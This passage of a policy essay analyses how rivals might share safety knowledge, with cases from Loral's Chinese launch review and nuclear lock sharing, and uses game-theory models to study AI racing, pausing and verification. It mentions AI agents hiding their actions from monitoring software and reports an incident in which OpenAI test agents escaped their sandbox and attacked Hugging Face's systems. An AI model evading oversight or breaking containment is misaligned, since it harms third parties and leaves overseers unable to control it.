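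Loral had no licence for this work. On 11 April members of its security committee had agreed that the State Department should see any report before China did, but nobody told the reviewers. On 10 May a Loral engineer faxed the report to China Great Wall. An American export official learned of the review from an article in the trade paper *Space News*, and the government ordered the companies to stop.

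About ten days after the report arrived, Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame, which they had ruled out at the Beijing meetings. In September, China Great Wall dropped its original explanation and blamed failed joints in an amplifier for the frame. In April 1997, the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which developed the rockets, announced 44 corrective actions that together addressed every recommendation in the review.

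### How much the review helped Chinese missiles

Advice on a satellite launcher can help a missile programme because launchers and missiles are closely related. According to *China*, a 2003 Congressional Research Service report, the Long March 2, 3 and 4 rockets use the DF-5A intercontinental missile as their booster. The same state corporation oversaw work on rockets and missiles, and a senior official from a Beijing guidance institute attended both rounds of the review.

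Skill in diagnosis can also carry over to machines that share no parts. After a crash, engineers list the faults that might have caused it, work out what signals each fault would have produced, and compare these with the recorded data. The Chinese team had settled on an explanation that fitted only some of the data. Engineers who learn to test competing explanations this way can do the same after a failed missile test, even if the missile uses a different guidance system. In 1998 an American interagency team said its greatest technical concern was China's exposure to this Western way of diagnosing failures. *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, from the House Select Committee led by Christopher Cox, raised the same concern about Hughes, which had advised China after another launch failure.

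American agencies disagreed about the damage.

| Who assessed the review | When | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | June 1996 | The report gave China's missile programme no significant technology |
| Defense Department | August 1996 | Potential for moderate harm; the review very likely led China to the true fault |
| State Department | March 1997 | The information could significantly improve the rocket's guidance system |
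| Defense Department's export-control office | May 1997 | A serious violation, likely to make Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable |
| Team from several agencies | July 1998 | China may have found the fault sooner and learned better methods of diagnosis |

The CIA looked for missile technology in the written report, while the Defense Department also considered how weeks of contact with the reviewers might change the way Chinese engineers worked.

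In a statement of May 1998, Loral said that the Chinese alone had investigated the crash and found a defective solder joint, which it called a "low-tech" matter. It said that the reviewers had agreed with the finding, had run no tests of their own and, as far as its engineers could tell, had passed on no significant technology. Loral admitted that the review team had broken company policy by sending the report to China before consulting the State Department. Hughes found in its own inquiry that its employees had exported nothing without authorisation.

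Given the timing of the Chinese tests, the review probably contributed something to finding the fault. A hint about where to look can be valuable, as Soviet readers of the Smyth Report found in the 1940s. The evidence of military benefit is weaker. The 1998 team thought China was unlikely to use this guidance system in future intercontinental missiles. The House committee's technical expert thought the system could be adapted for such a missile, but would need strengthening to survive on a mobile launcher. He or she also thought China would probably choose a better system if it had one.

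China also reported 27 successful space launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002, and the Congressional Research Service noted that this raised questions about American help. But China already had good reason to improve quality control after losing three rockets carrying American-built satellites in just over three years. Nobody can say how many of the 27 launches would have failed without the review.

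The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, but the companies settled civil claims with the government. Loral agreed to pay a $20 million fine in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in early 2003. The settlements covered breaches of export rules but did not resolve the argument about Chinese missiles.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

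The American government has sometimes shared safety knowledge with a military rival. The best-known example is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the code. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one base they found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

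The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a nuclear war. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton discussed the American locks at a public conference in Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It could do so because both countries would benefit and the first locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

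The useful idea was to put a lock in the arming circuit and keep the code away from the people guarding the bomb. Soviet engineers could apply this idea without seeing an American warhead, though they would still have to design a lock to fit their own. Later American locks sit deeper inside the weapon and work with its other safety devices, which makes them harder to bypass. Explaining one of these locks well enough for a rival to copy it would also require explaining much of the warhead.

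Companies use a similar method to protect satellite designs. Before a launch, engineers must calculate how the rocket and satellite will shake together. A Chinese rebuttal of the House committee's charges, available from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999), explains that they can do this with a condensed mathematical model of the satellite. The launch company learns how the satellite will respond to the rocket's movements but cannot reconstruct its structure from the model.

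Sharing the locks did not require the United States to trust the Soviet Union. Suppose that a rival's weapons have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost a country 1,000 points. If a lock halves that chance, explaining it saves the country an expected 5 points a year. Sharing is worthwhile if leakage costs less than 5 points a year, even if the rival goes on building weapons and offers nothing in return. In general, sharing pays when

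a × L > K,

where a is the reduction in the chance of an accident, L is the harm the accident would do to the country that shares, and K is the cost of leakage. The probability that the rival will cooperate does not appear in this condition, although K will be larger if the rival is likely to use what it learns in an attack.

### When America shared and when it refused

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that a government that wants to make a rival safer cannot always do so, because some technologies are much harder to transfer than others. A government can explain a simple device in a speech or short document. More complex devices depend on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully write down, such as an engineer's sense of which odd reading to investigate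 first. People usually acquire it by working together, which gives each side more chances to learn what the other wants to hide. Ding therefore thinks complex transfers depend on experts who already know and trust one another.

American export rules also cover this kind of knowledge. Anyone may give a foreigner an encyclopaedia article, but an experienced engineer who hands over the same article during a technical discussion may be providing a "defence service" that needs a licence, because choosing the right article at the right moment conveys expertise. Loral had wrongly told its reviewers that they could freely discuss anything already public.

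American dealings with Russia and China in the 1990s fit Ding's argument. American and Soviet weapons scientists had worked together in 1988, when each side measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they began visiting each other's laboratories, and in 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. American and Chinese weapons scientists had much less shared experience. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided against sharing PALs with China, for fear of revealing too much about American weapons.

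According to the same article, officials in the next administration had this fear about Pakistan. The United States instead spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons in other ways, including training and equipment such as night-vision goggles. Pakistani officials had their own reason to refuse American locks. They suspected that a lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads. A safety device can therefore let its supplier sabotage the recipient, or at least make the recipient worry about sabotage.

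Contact between experts probably made the Russian exchanges easier, but it cannot explain all the difference. The United States also had more to fear from Russia in 1992. Russia had inherited thousands of warheads and could barely pay the people guarding them, so L and a were both large. China had a much smaller arsenal and a stable government, and its relations with the United States had been poor since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of trust between scientists from the effects of these differences.

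Contact between experts is also easy to lose. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when scientific exchanges resumed in the 1970s, China was a latecomer and eager to learn, while the Americans led the field and wanted to continue work that the revolution of 1949 had interrupted. This imbalance made the exchanges useful, but it also meant that leaks were mostly a risk for the Americans. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together for several years in the 1990s, until accusations of spying, including some from the Cox committee, ended the programme.

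Later exchanges stayed further from weapon design. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protecting nuclear and radioactive materials from terrorists. The American and Chinese governments also opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit group that helps run meetings there, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

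### Which AI safety research would leak least

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of technical AI safety research would be least dangerous for rivals to share. They considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They treated the danger of advancing capabilities as two separate risks, because research that improves everyone's systems raises different concerns from research that mainly helps a rival catch up. The table sets out the main risks in the four areas they compared.

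| Area of research | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Partners learn about chips or data-centre security, or plant a flaw that lets them fake compliance | Develop the tools openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents | A government steers the standards to favour its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
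| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software | A partner uses the computers for dangerous work or tampers with them | Control how partners use the computers, or share only general testing software |
| Evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how safe they are | Partners learn how to get more out of a model, or learn about weak points in national defences | Test for less sensitive problems, such as bias or false statements |

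Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification usually checks a claim about a system without improving the system itself. For example, two governments could develop a way to prove how much computing power a training run used without either learning how to train a better model. Protocols are safer still in most respects because they record existing knowledge. The danger of cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations depends heavily on what rivals share, and Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid these areas.

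Bucknall and colleagues reached this ranking by reasoning through examples in each area, and did not measure what a rival had gained from any exchange. They also set aside the benefits of cooperating in particular areas. This matters because a protocol that contains only common knowledge leaks little, but a rival may also learn little about safety from it. In the inequality above, both K and a would be small.

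The lesson of the nuclear locks is also harder to apply to AI, because a general principle can be as valuable as a detailed design. One technique for getting better answers from language models was to tell them to "think step by step". Testers used it to find out how capable a model actually was, and developers later built it into some of their systems. Anyone who heard those four words could use the technique at once, whereas a Soviet engineer who had heard about coded locks still had to build one.

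In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers writing about AI safety, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Cooperation in AI more generally has produced advances that both China and the United States used. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The laboratory, which Microsoft set up in 1998, helped Chinese AI to develop, but American companies could use the published design too. It would be very hard to calculate which country gained more.

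Governments that were already friendly have cooperated more closely. In 2024, American and British government institutes jointly tested o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, before its release. A wider group of institutes ran a trial using testing software from Britain and Singapore. These exercises show that governments can test models together, but not how much information would leak if a rival took part. The United States and China have cooperated in ways that reveal less. They agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Both also took part in a 30-country scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

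### The danger of an unsafe rival

Refusing to share anything would prevent this kind of leakage, but an accident in one country can harm others. In 1986, the Soviet Union's reactor at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, writes that the reactor's designers seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety, and he fears that AI developers under competitive pressure will do the same. A country could then suffer from a rival's unsafe AI system even if it made no mistakes itself. Trager suggests that governments might share technical safeguards against the misuse of AI, as the United States shared PALs.

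Safety knowledge might also encourage a rival to take more risks. A government with reliable locks can send nuclear weapons to more distant bases, and an AI company that can control its models better may deploy them sooner. If so, the benefit of sharing would be smaller than it first appears, and could even be negative. The same objection applied in principle to the American locks, but they dealt with a specific danger and did not make a bomb more powerful. The objection is stronger for AI because AI safety methods often make a system more useful as well as safer.

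RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends caution for this reason. It suggests the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and focus on risk management procedures and incident reports. Bucknall and colleagues also favour protocols, but they would include joint research on verification, which is technical and may require the rivals to know each other's chips in detail. The two recommendations therefore differ on the research that rivals would need to check each other's compliance with a pause in frontier AI.

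RAND also warns that cooperation later may depend on contact between experts now. If Ding is right about tacit knowledge, meetings that avoid technical subjects may not build enough familiarity for experts to handle a complex problem together in a crisis. Experts could begin by sharing incident reports. If an American laboratory found that its AI agents had learned to hide their actions from monitoring software, it could tell Chinese researchers what warning signs to look for without explaining how it had trained the agents. The Chinese researchers could then check their own systems, but they would also learn that the American laboratory's monitoring had failed.

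## AI companies that would slow down only if their rivals did

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country joined in. He replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In another session, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, said he wished there were five to ten years to prepare for AI that surpasses people at everything, but he expected it in perhaps one or two.

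The moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with them. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he was much less worried about DeepMind. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to its adversaries, the remaining competition would be between him and DeepMind's Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

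Transformer called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, but the remarks fit a stag hunt equally well. A chief executive who would rather see everyone pause than everyone race values C above R, as players do in both games. The games differ in whether a company would keep advancing after its rivals had stopped, and support for a joint pause doesn't show whether it would.

In a June essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". If sincere, this means that Anthropic values joint restraint (C) above racing ahead while its rivals hold back (T), as in a stag hunt. But a company that meant to cheat might make the same offer, because making it requires no sacrifice and could persuade rivals to stop.

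### How shared danger changes the game

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) works out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In his model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Starting earns a player 1 point and the other player nothing, but it does expected damage H to both. The result depends on H and on how much damage a second project would add.

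| Damage from one project (H) | A second project adds as much again | It adds half as much | It adds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both gain from racing | Both gain from racing | Both gain from racing |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Both gain from racing |
| 1.5 | Neither would start, whatever the other did | Stag hunt, required trust 1/3 | Stag hunt, required trust 2/3 |

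Conitzer analysed the two extremes and thought the truth probably lay between them. The column for half as much damage applies his payoffs to a case between the two.

A second project adds no damage if, for example, self-improving AI either always ends in catastrophe or never does. C is then 0, T and R are both 1 − H, and S is −H, so required trust is 1/H when H is above 1. It falls from 2/3 to 1/10 as H rises from 1.5 to 10. In the earlier examples a worse S made cooperation harder, but here a worse disaster makes it easier, because the disaster strikes a company whether or not it held back. Raising H lowers R and S equally, so an exploited company still ends up only 1 point worse off than if it had not held back. Commercial losses make cooperation harder. If a company that holds back also loses business worth 1 point to its rival, required trust at H = 1.5 rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

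Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each likes candles but would never light one if he lived there alone. But if he expects his neighbour to light candles, the house is in danger anyway, so he may as well enjoy his own. Conitzer thinks people could drift into this absurd position out of habit if they had always lit tiny candles safely and then shops sold only large ones. Similarly, AI companies have grown used to everyone pressing ahead with weaker systems.

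### When a company would stop

Both players in that game choose once, whereas companies develop their technology over years and can watch each other. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled such a race in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). The paper opens with Amodei's remark about enforceable agreements. He was speaking of foreign adversaries, but Fudenberg and Koh apply it to companies and note that their two players could also be countries.

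Each of the two firms advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the risk of disaster at any moment, depends only on the leading firm's technology level and never falls as that level rises. Once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

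A firm that continues for another moment increases all its future profits by some proportion and risks losing all of them. If its rival has stopped, it should therefore stop as soon as

proportional growth in profit from its own technology ≤ hazard.

The firm's discount rate, which measures its impatience, does not matter here because the gain and the possible loss both apply to all its future profits.

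In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a market. If a firm's technology is at x and its rival's at y, its profit is

A × e^(0.3x) × e^x / (e^x + e^y),

where A sets the size of the market. The hazard after t years is 0.2 × e^(0.4t), so it starts at 20 per cent a year and grows. When the firms are level, more technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 80 per cent a year. Of this, 30 points come from a more valuable product and 50 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard reaches 80 per cent after ln(4) / 0.4 years, or about three and a half.

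If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would ignore the 50 points, because neither can gain share while the other keeps up. They would stop when the hazard reached 30 per cent.

| Who decides | Hazard when they stop | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms bound to stop together | 30% a year | 1.0 | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never started | 43% a year | 1.9 | 44% |
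| Two competing firms that see each other stop | 80% a year | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh chose these values to illustrate the model, and the chances of disaster follow from the hazard formula. They prove that competing firms must stop somewhere between the points in the last two rows. In the equilibrium they calculate for these values, both firms continue to the later point. Competition more than triples the chance of disaster compared with a binding agreement, although neither firm is hiding anything.

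The example also shows that one race can contain both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Between years 1.0 and 3.5, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma because both would gain by stopping together, but each would carry on if the other stopped. After year 3.5, each would rather stop if the other did, as in a stag hunt. Both firms will then stop, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and will have no reason to continue. Two hunters who had to choose at the same moment could still fail to cooperate.

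### Slow detection

A firm may instead learn of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the disaster its rival may cause. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes.

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the firms have already reached the dangerous stage. A firm's profit grows at 50 per cent a year with its own technology and shrinks at 25 per cent a year with its rival's. The hazard is 100 per cent a year, so a continuing race lasts one year on average, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. With these numbers, an endless race is sustainable only if the average detection delay is more than 15 years. If each firm is sure that the other is rational, even very slow detection rules out an endless race.

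Faster detection creates a smaller problem. Each firm would like to stop second and gain a little ground, so they wait for each other. They cannot wait long, because a shorter detection delay reduces the advantage of stopping second but not the danger of continuing. Under some further conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

### Doubts about the rival

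Matters get worse if the rival may be what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type", one that never stops whatever happens. The table shows a firm's prospects in the same example, with an average delay of two years.

| What happens | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops once it notices | 5.5 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops once it notices | 3.2 |
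| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Suppose there is a date on which rational firms are expected to stop. Each firm can stop then or race on until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. This is a stag hunt in which a firm gets 10.0 if both stop on the date (C), 5.5 if it races on while its rival stops (T), 1.2 if both race on (R) and 0.7 if it stops alone (S). By the usual formula, stopping on the date requires trust of about 9 per cent, where trust is the probability that the rival is rational. Without such a date, one firm has to go first and can hope for only 3.2 instead of 10.0, which raises the required trust to about 17 per cent.

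If trust is below the lower threshold of 9 per cent, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above the upper threshold of 17 per cent, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise probably race for ever, so an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises. At 50 per cent trust, the probability of such a race is at most about 4 per cent.

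Changing the speed of detection moves the thresholds in opposite directions.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |

Better monitoring can make early stopping impossible before further improvements make it possible again. Suppose two firms each see a one-in-twelve chance that the other is rational. If confirming that a rival has stopped takes four years, they can stop together, because waiting for confirmation would mean years of extra danger. If it takes two years, waiting is safe enough to be tempting, so each firm expects the other to wait, and both race. If it takes six months, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

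This is a reason not to assume that every improvement in verification helps, but in the example it applies only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Companies with more trust than that lose nothing from faster detection. The thresholds are low because racing in the example is extremely dangerous, and companies that saw less danger would need more trust to slow down.

Information about rivals has a different effect in an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed in building the first powerful AI, and the danger grows as they learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to sacrifice safety. Each team chooses only once, so, as Fudenberg and Koh note, teams in the model cannot watch a rival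 and respond. Teams may race faster if they learn that a rival is nearly level, but they may also stop racing if they learn that it has stopped.

### Pausing alone in 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning training and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development. Axios reported that OpenAI announced in August that, as part of this slowdown, it had stopped deployment-focused training for two weeks. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September.

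OpenAI did not make these pauses conditional on a rival doing the same. A company that finds its safeguards failing has learned that its hazard is higher than it thought. It may then do best to stop whatever others do, as in the case in Conitzer's game where neither player would start. It also has customers and a reputation to protect. Such a pause needs no verification, but it is weak evidence that the company would hold back for the sake of a joint agreement, especially if the company loses only a few weeks.

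### Offers that depend on others

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models, without halting it, so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he believes even an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

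He proposed that each leading company admit independent evaluators with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. These last two proposals need the consent of others, whereas a company can admit evaluators by itself. Admitting them does not slow the company down, but it could help rivals learn sooner whether the company had kept a promise to slow down. The time rivals take to learn this is the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

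Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Altman's promise was the most specific of these replies, but it did not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

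Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that would not reduce the danger, because the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from selling it. Real systems can do harm both during development and after release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an internal research model. Rivals can also see a delayed product much more easily than a halted experiment, so the restraint that is easiest to check may not limit the riskiest work.

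The evaluators have not had all the access that Amodei described. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies gave them access but withheld some things, partly to protect intellectual property. This is a commercial form of the transparency–security trade-off. Rivals may also doubt an evaluator that depends on the company it examines. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article hostile to the plan, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

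In his second essay on pacing, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also stressed the technology's benefits, said he believed companies could build it safely, and promised to stop if Anthropic no longer could. thezvi complains that he did not say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Without that answer, it is unclear whether Amodei values C above R. If he does not, he would refuse a complete pause even with perfect verification, so he is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Such a refusal would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June, unless he would accept a short pause and reject a long one.

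### Where real companies differ from the model

Real pauses can end, as OpenAI's did. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their upper limit on the race assumes that stopping is permanent. If firms can restart, the threat of restarting might hold both to an earlier stop, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, or it might sustain a longer race.

The danger may also outlast the race. A company that stops training new models still runs its existing ones, and someone might steal or misuse them. If the hazard persists after both firms stop, stopping saves a firm only from the further increase in risk. Its condition becomes

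proportional growth in profit ≤ (growth of the hazard per year) / (discount rate + hazard).

In the market-share example, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, the right side can never exceed 0.4. When two firms are level, their profits grow at a rate of 0.8, so they would never want to stop, however dangerous the technology became. Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having "nothing left to lose".

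The two firms in the model also know the hazard and agree on it. Real AI companies disagree about the risk, and Conitzer thinks nobody yet understands what recursive self-improvement would lead to. A rational company that puts the hazard at a tenth of its rival's estimate will keep going long after the rival wants to stop. It will look like a crazy type to the rival, so honest disagreement can reduce trust as much as bad faith does.

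The model treats all firms alike, so it doesn't matter which one leads. But Felstead suggests that each company may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should stay ahead. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A company that believes this faces a lower S than the model assumes, because holding back would raise the chance of disaster as well as reduce its profits.

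### The legal risk of agreeing to slow down

Even companies that trusted one another might hesitate to sign an agreement to slow down, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing a justification, including agreements that simply limit output. A joint promise not to develop or release new models could closely resemble such an agreement.

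AI companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But the companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by individual states even if the federal government chose not to act.

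The legal risk depends on how a pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models until the problem is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact among the companies, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead points out that verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold but also help to prove that competitors made an agreement.

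Suspicion of such pacts is reasonable. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because expensive rules would burden new companies more than Anthropic or OpenAI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms would want to stop together even if the technology were perfectly safe, provided each loses more from the other's progress than it gains from its own. Their willingness to slow down therefore doesn't prove that they fear a disaster. The model also leaves out the customers who would miss out on better products.

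Holland & Knight note that embedded evaluators avoid the antitrust problem, since each company can admit them without consulting its competitors. An existing law on joint research only partly protects companies that coordinate further. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful coordination would need government mediation or antitrust exemptions. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and that guidance could at least explain when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause. Felstead prefers a statute that orders developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. However, an American statute would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and Amodei gave foreign competition as his reason for not slowing down when he spoke at Davos.

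## A proposed pause in frontier AI between the United States and China

Since American law does not bind Chinese developers, a general pause in frontier AI needs an agreement between the two governments. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which sets out a detailed plan for one, called Plan A. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but arrives in 2040 under Plan A.

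### What Plan A would require

Under the proposal, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Development would continue more slowly until 2035, when AI systems would reach the level of the best human experts. Both countries would then stop making more capable systems for five years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force AI laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

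During the pause, each government declares its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI). Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Developers may train models only in audited centres and must make their research transparent. Each country regulates its own companies, and the other country checks compliance.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. To make progress reversible, the plan would also let each side destroy the compute the other had added since signing if the deal broke down. This could be done with a kill switch or by placing new data centres within the other side's reach. For example, the United States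 might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada.

A kill switch reduces what a country can gain by cheating, but it also gives a rival a permanent means of sabotage, like the one Pakistani officials suspected was built into American nuclear locks.

### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official would worry about giving Washington that insight.

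In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, a date Berkowitz (2026) attributes to the White House in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. The channel's details were still unsettled on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, in a speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

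The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement, but stronger sources have not confirmed this.

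None of these agreements limits how either country trains AI models. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told a summit of Pacific economies that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). A five-year pause would control the technology, even though a deal between two countries need not be global regulation.

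### How much detection would deter cheating

Plan A can work only if each country has time to respond when the other cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how much time each would have and how much monitoring a pause would need. The model has a leader and a follower, whose positions resemble those of the United States and China.

In the main example, a country values survival at 1 point and full strategic control at 4. It gets half of the control if both countries pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 points and pausing 0.2. The payoffs are therefore

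- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

T is larger than C, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries race.

Now suppose that monitoring exposes a secret advance in time with probability q. The victim then restarts its own programme, so the cheat gets R instead of T. A country that expects its rival to comply does at least as well by complying if

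C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T.

Solving for q gives

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

The same expression gave the weight that players must put on the future in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In both cases a cheat gets T until the victim responds, and R afterwards.

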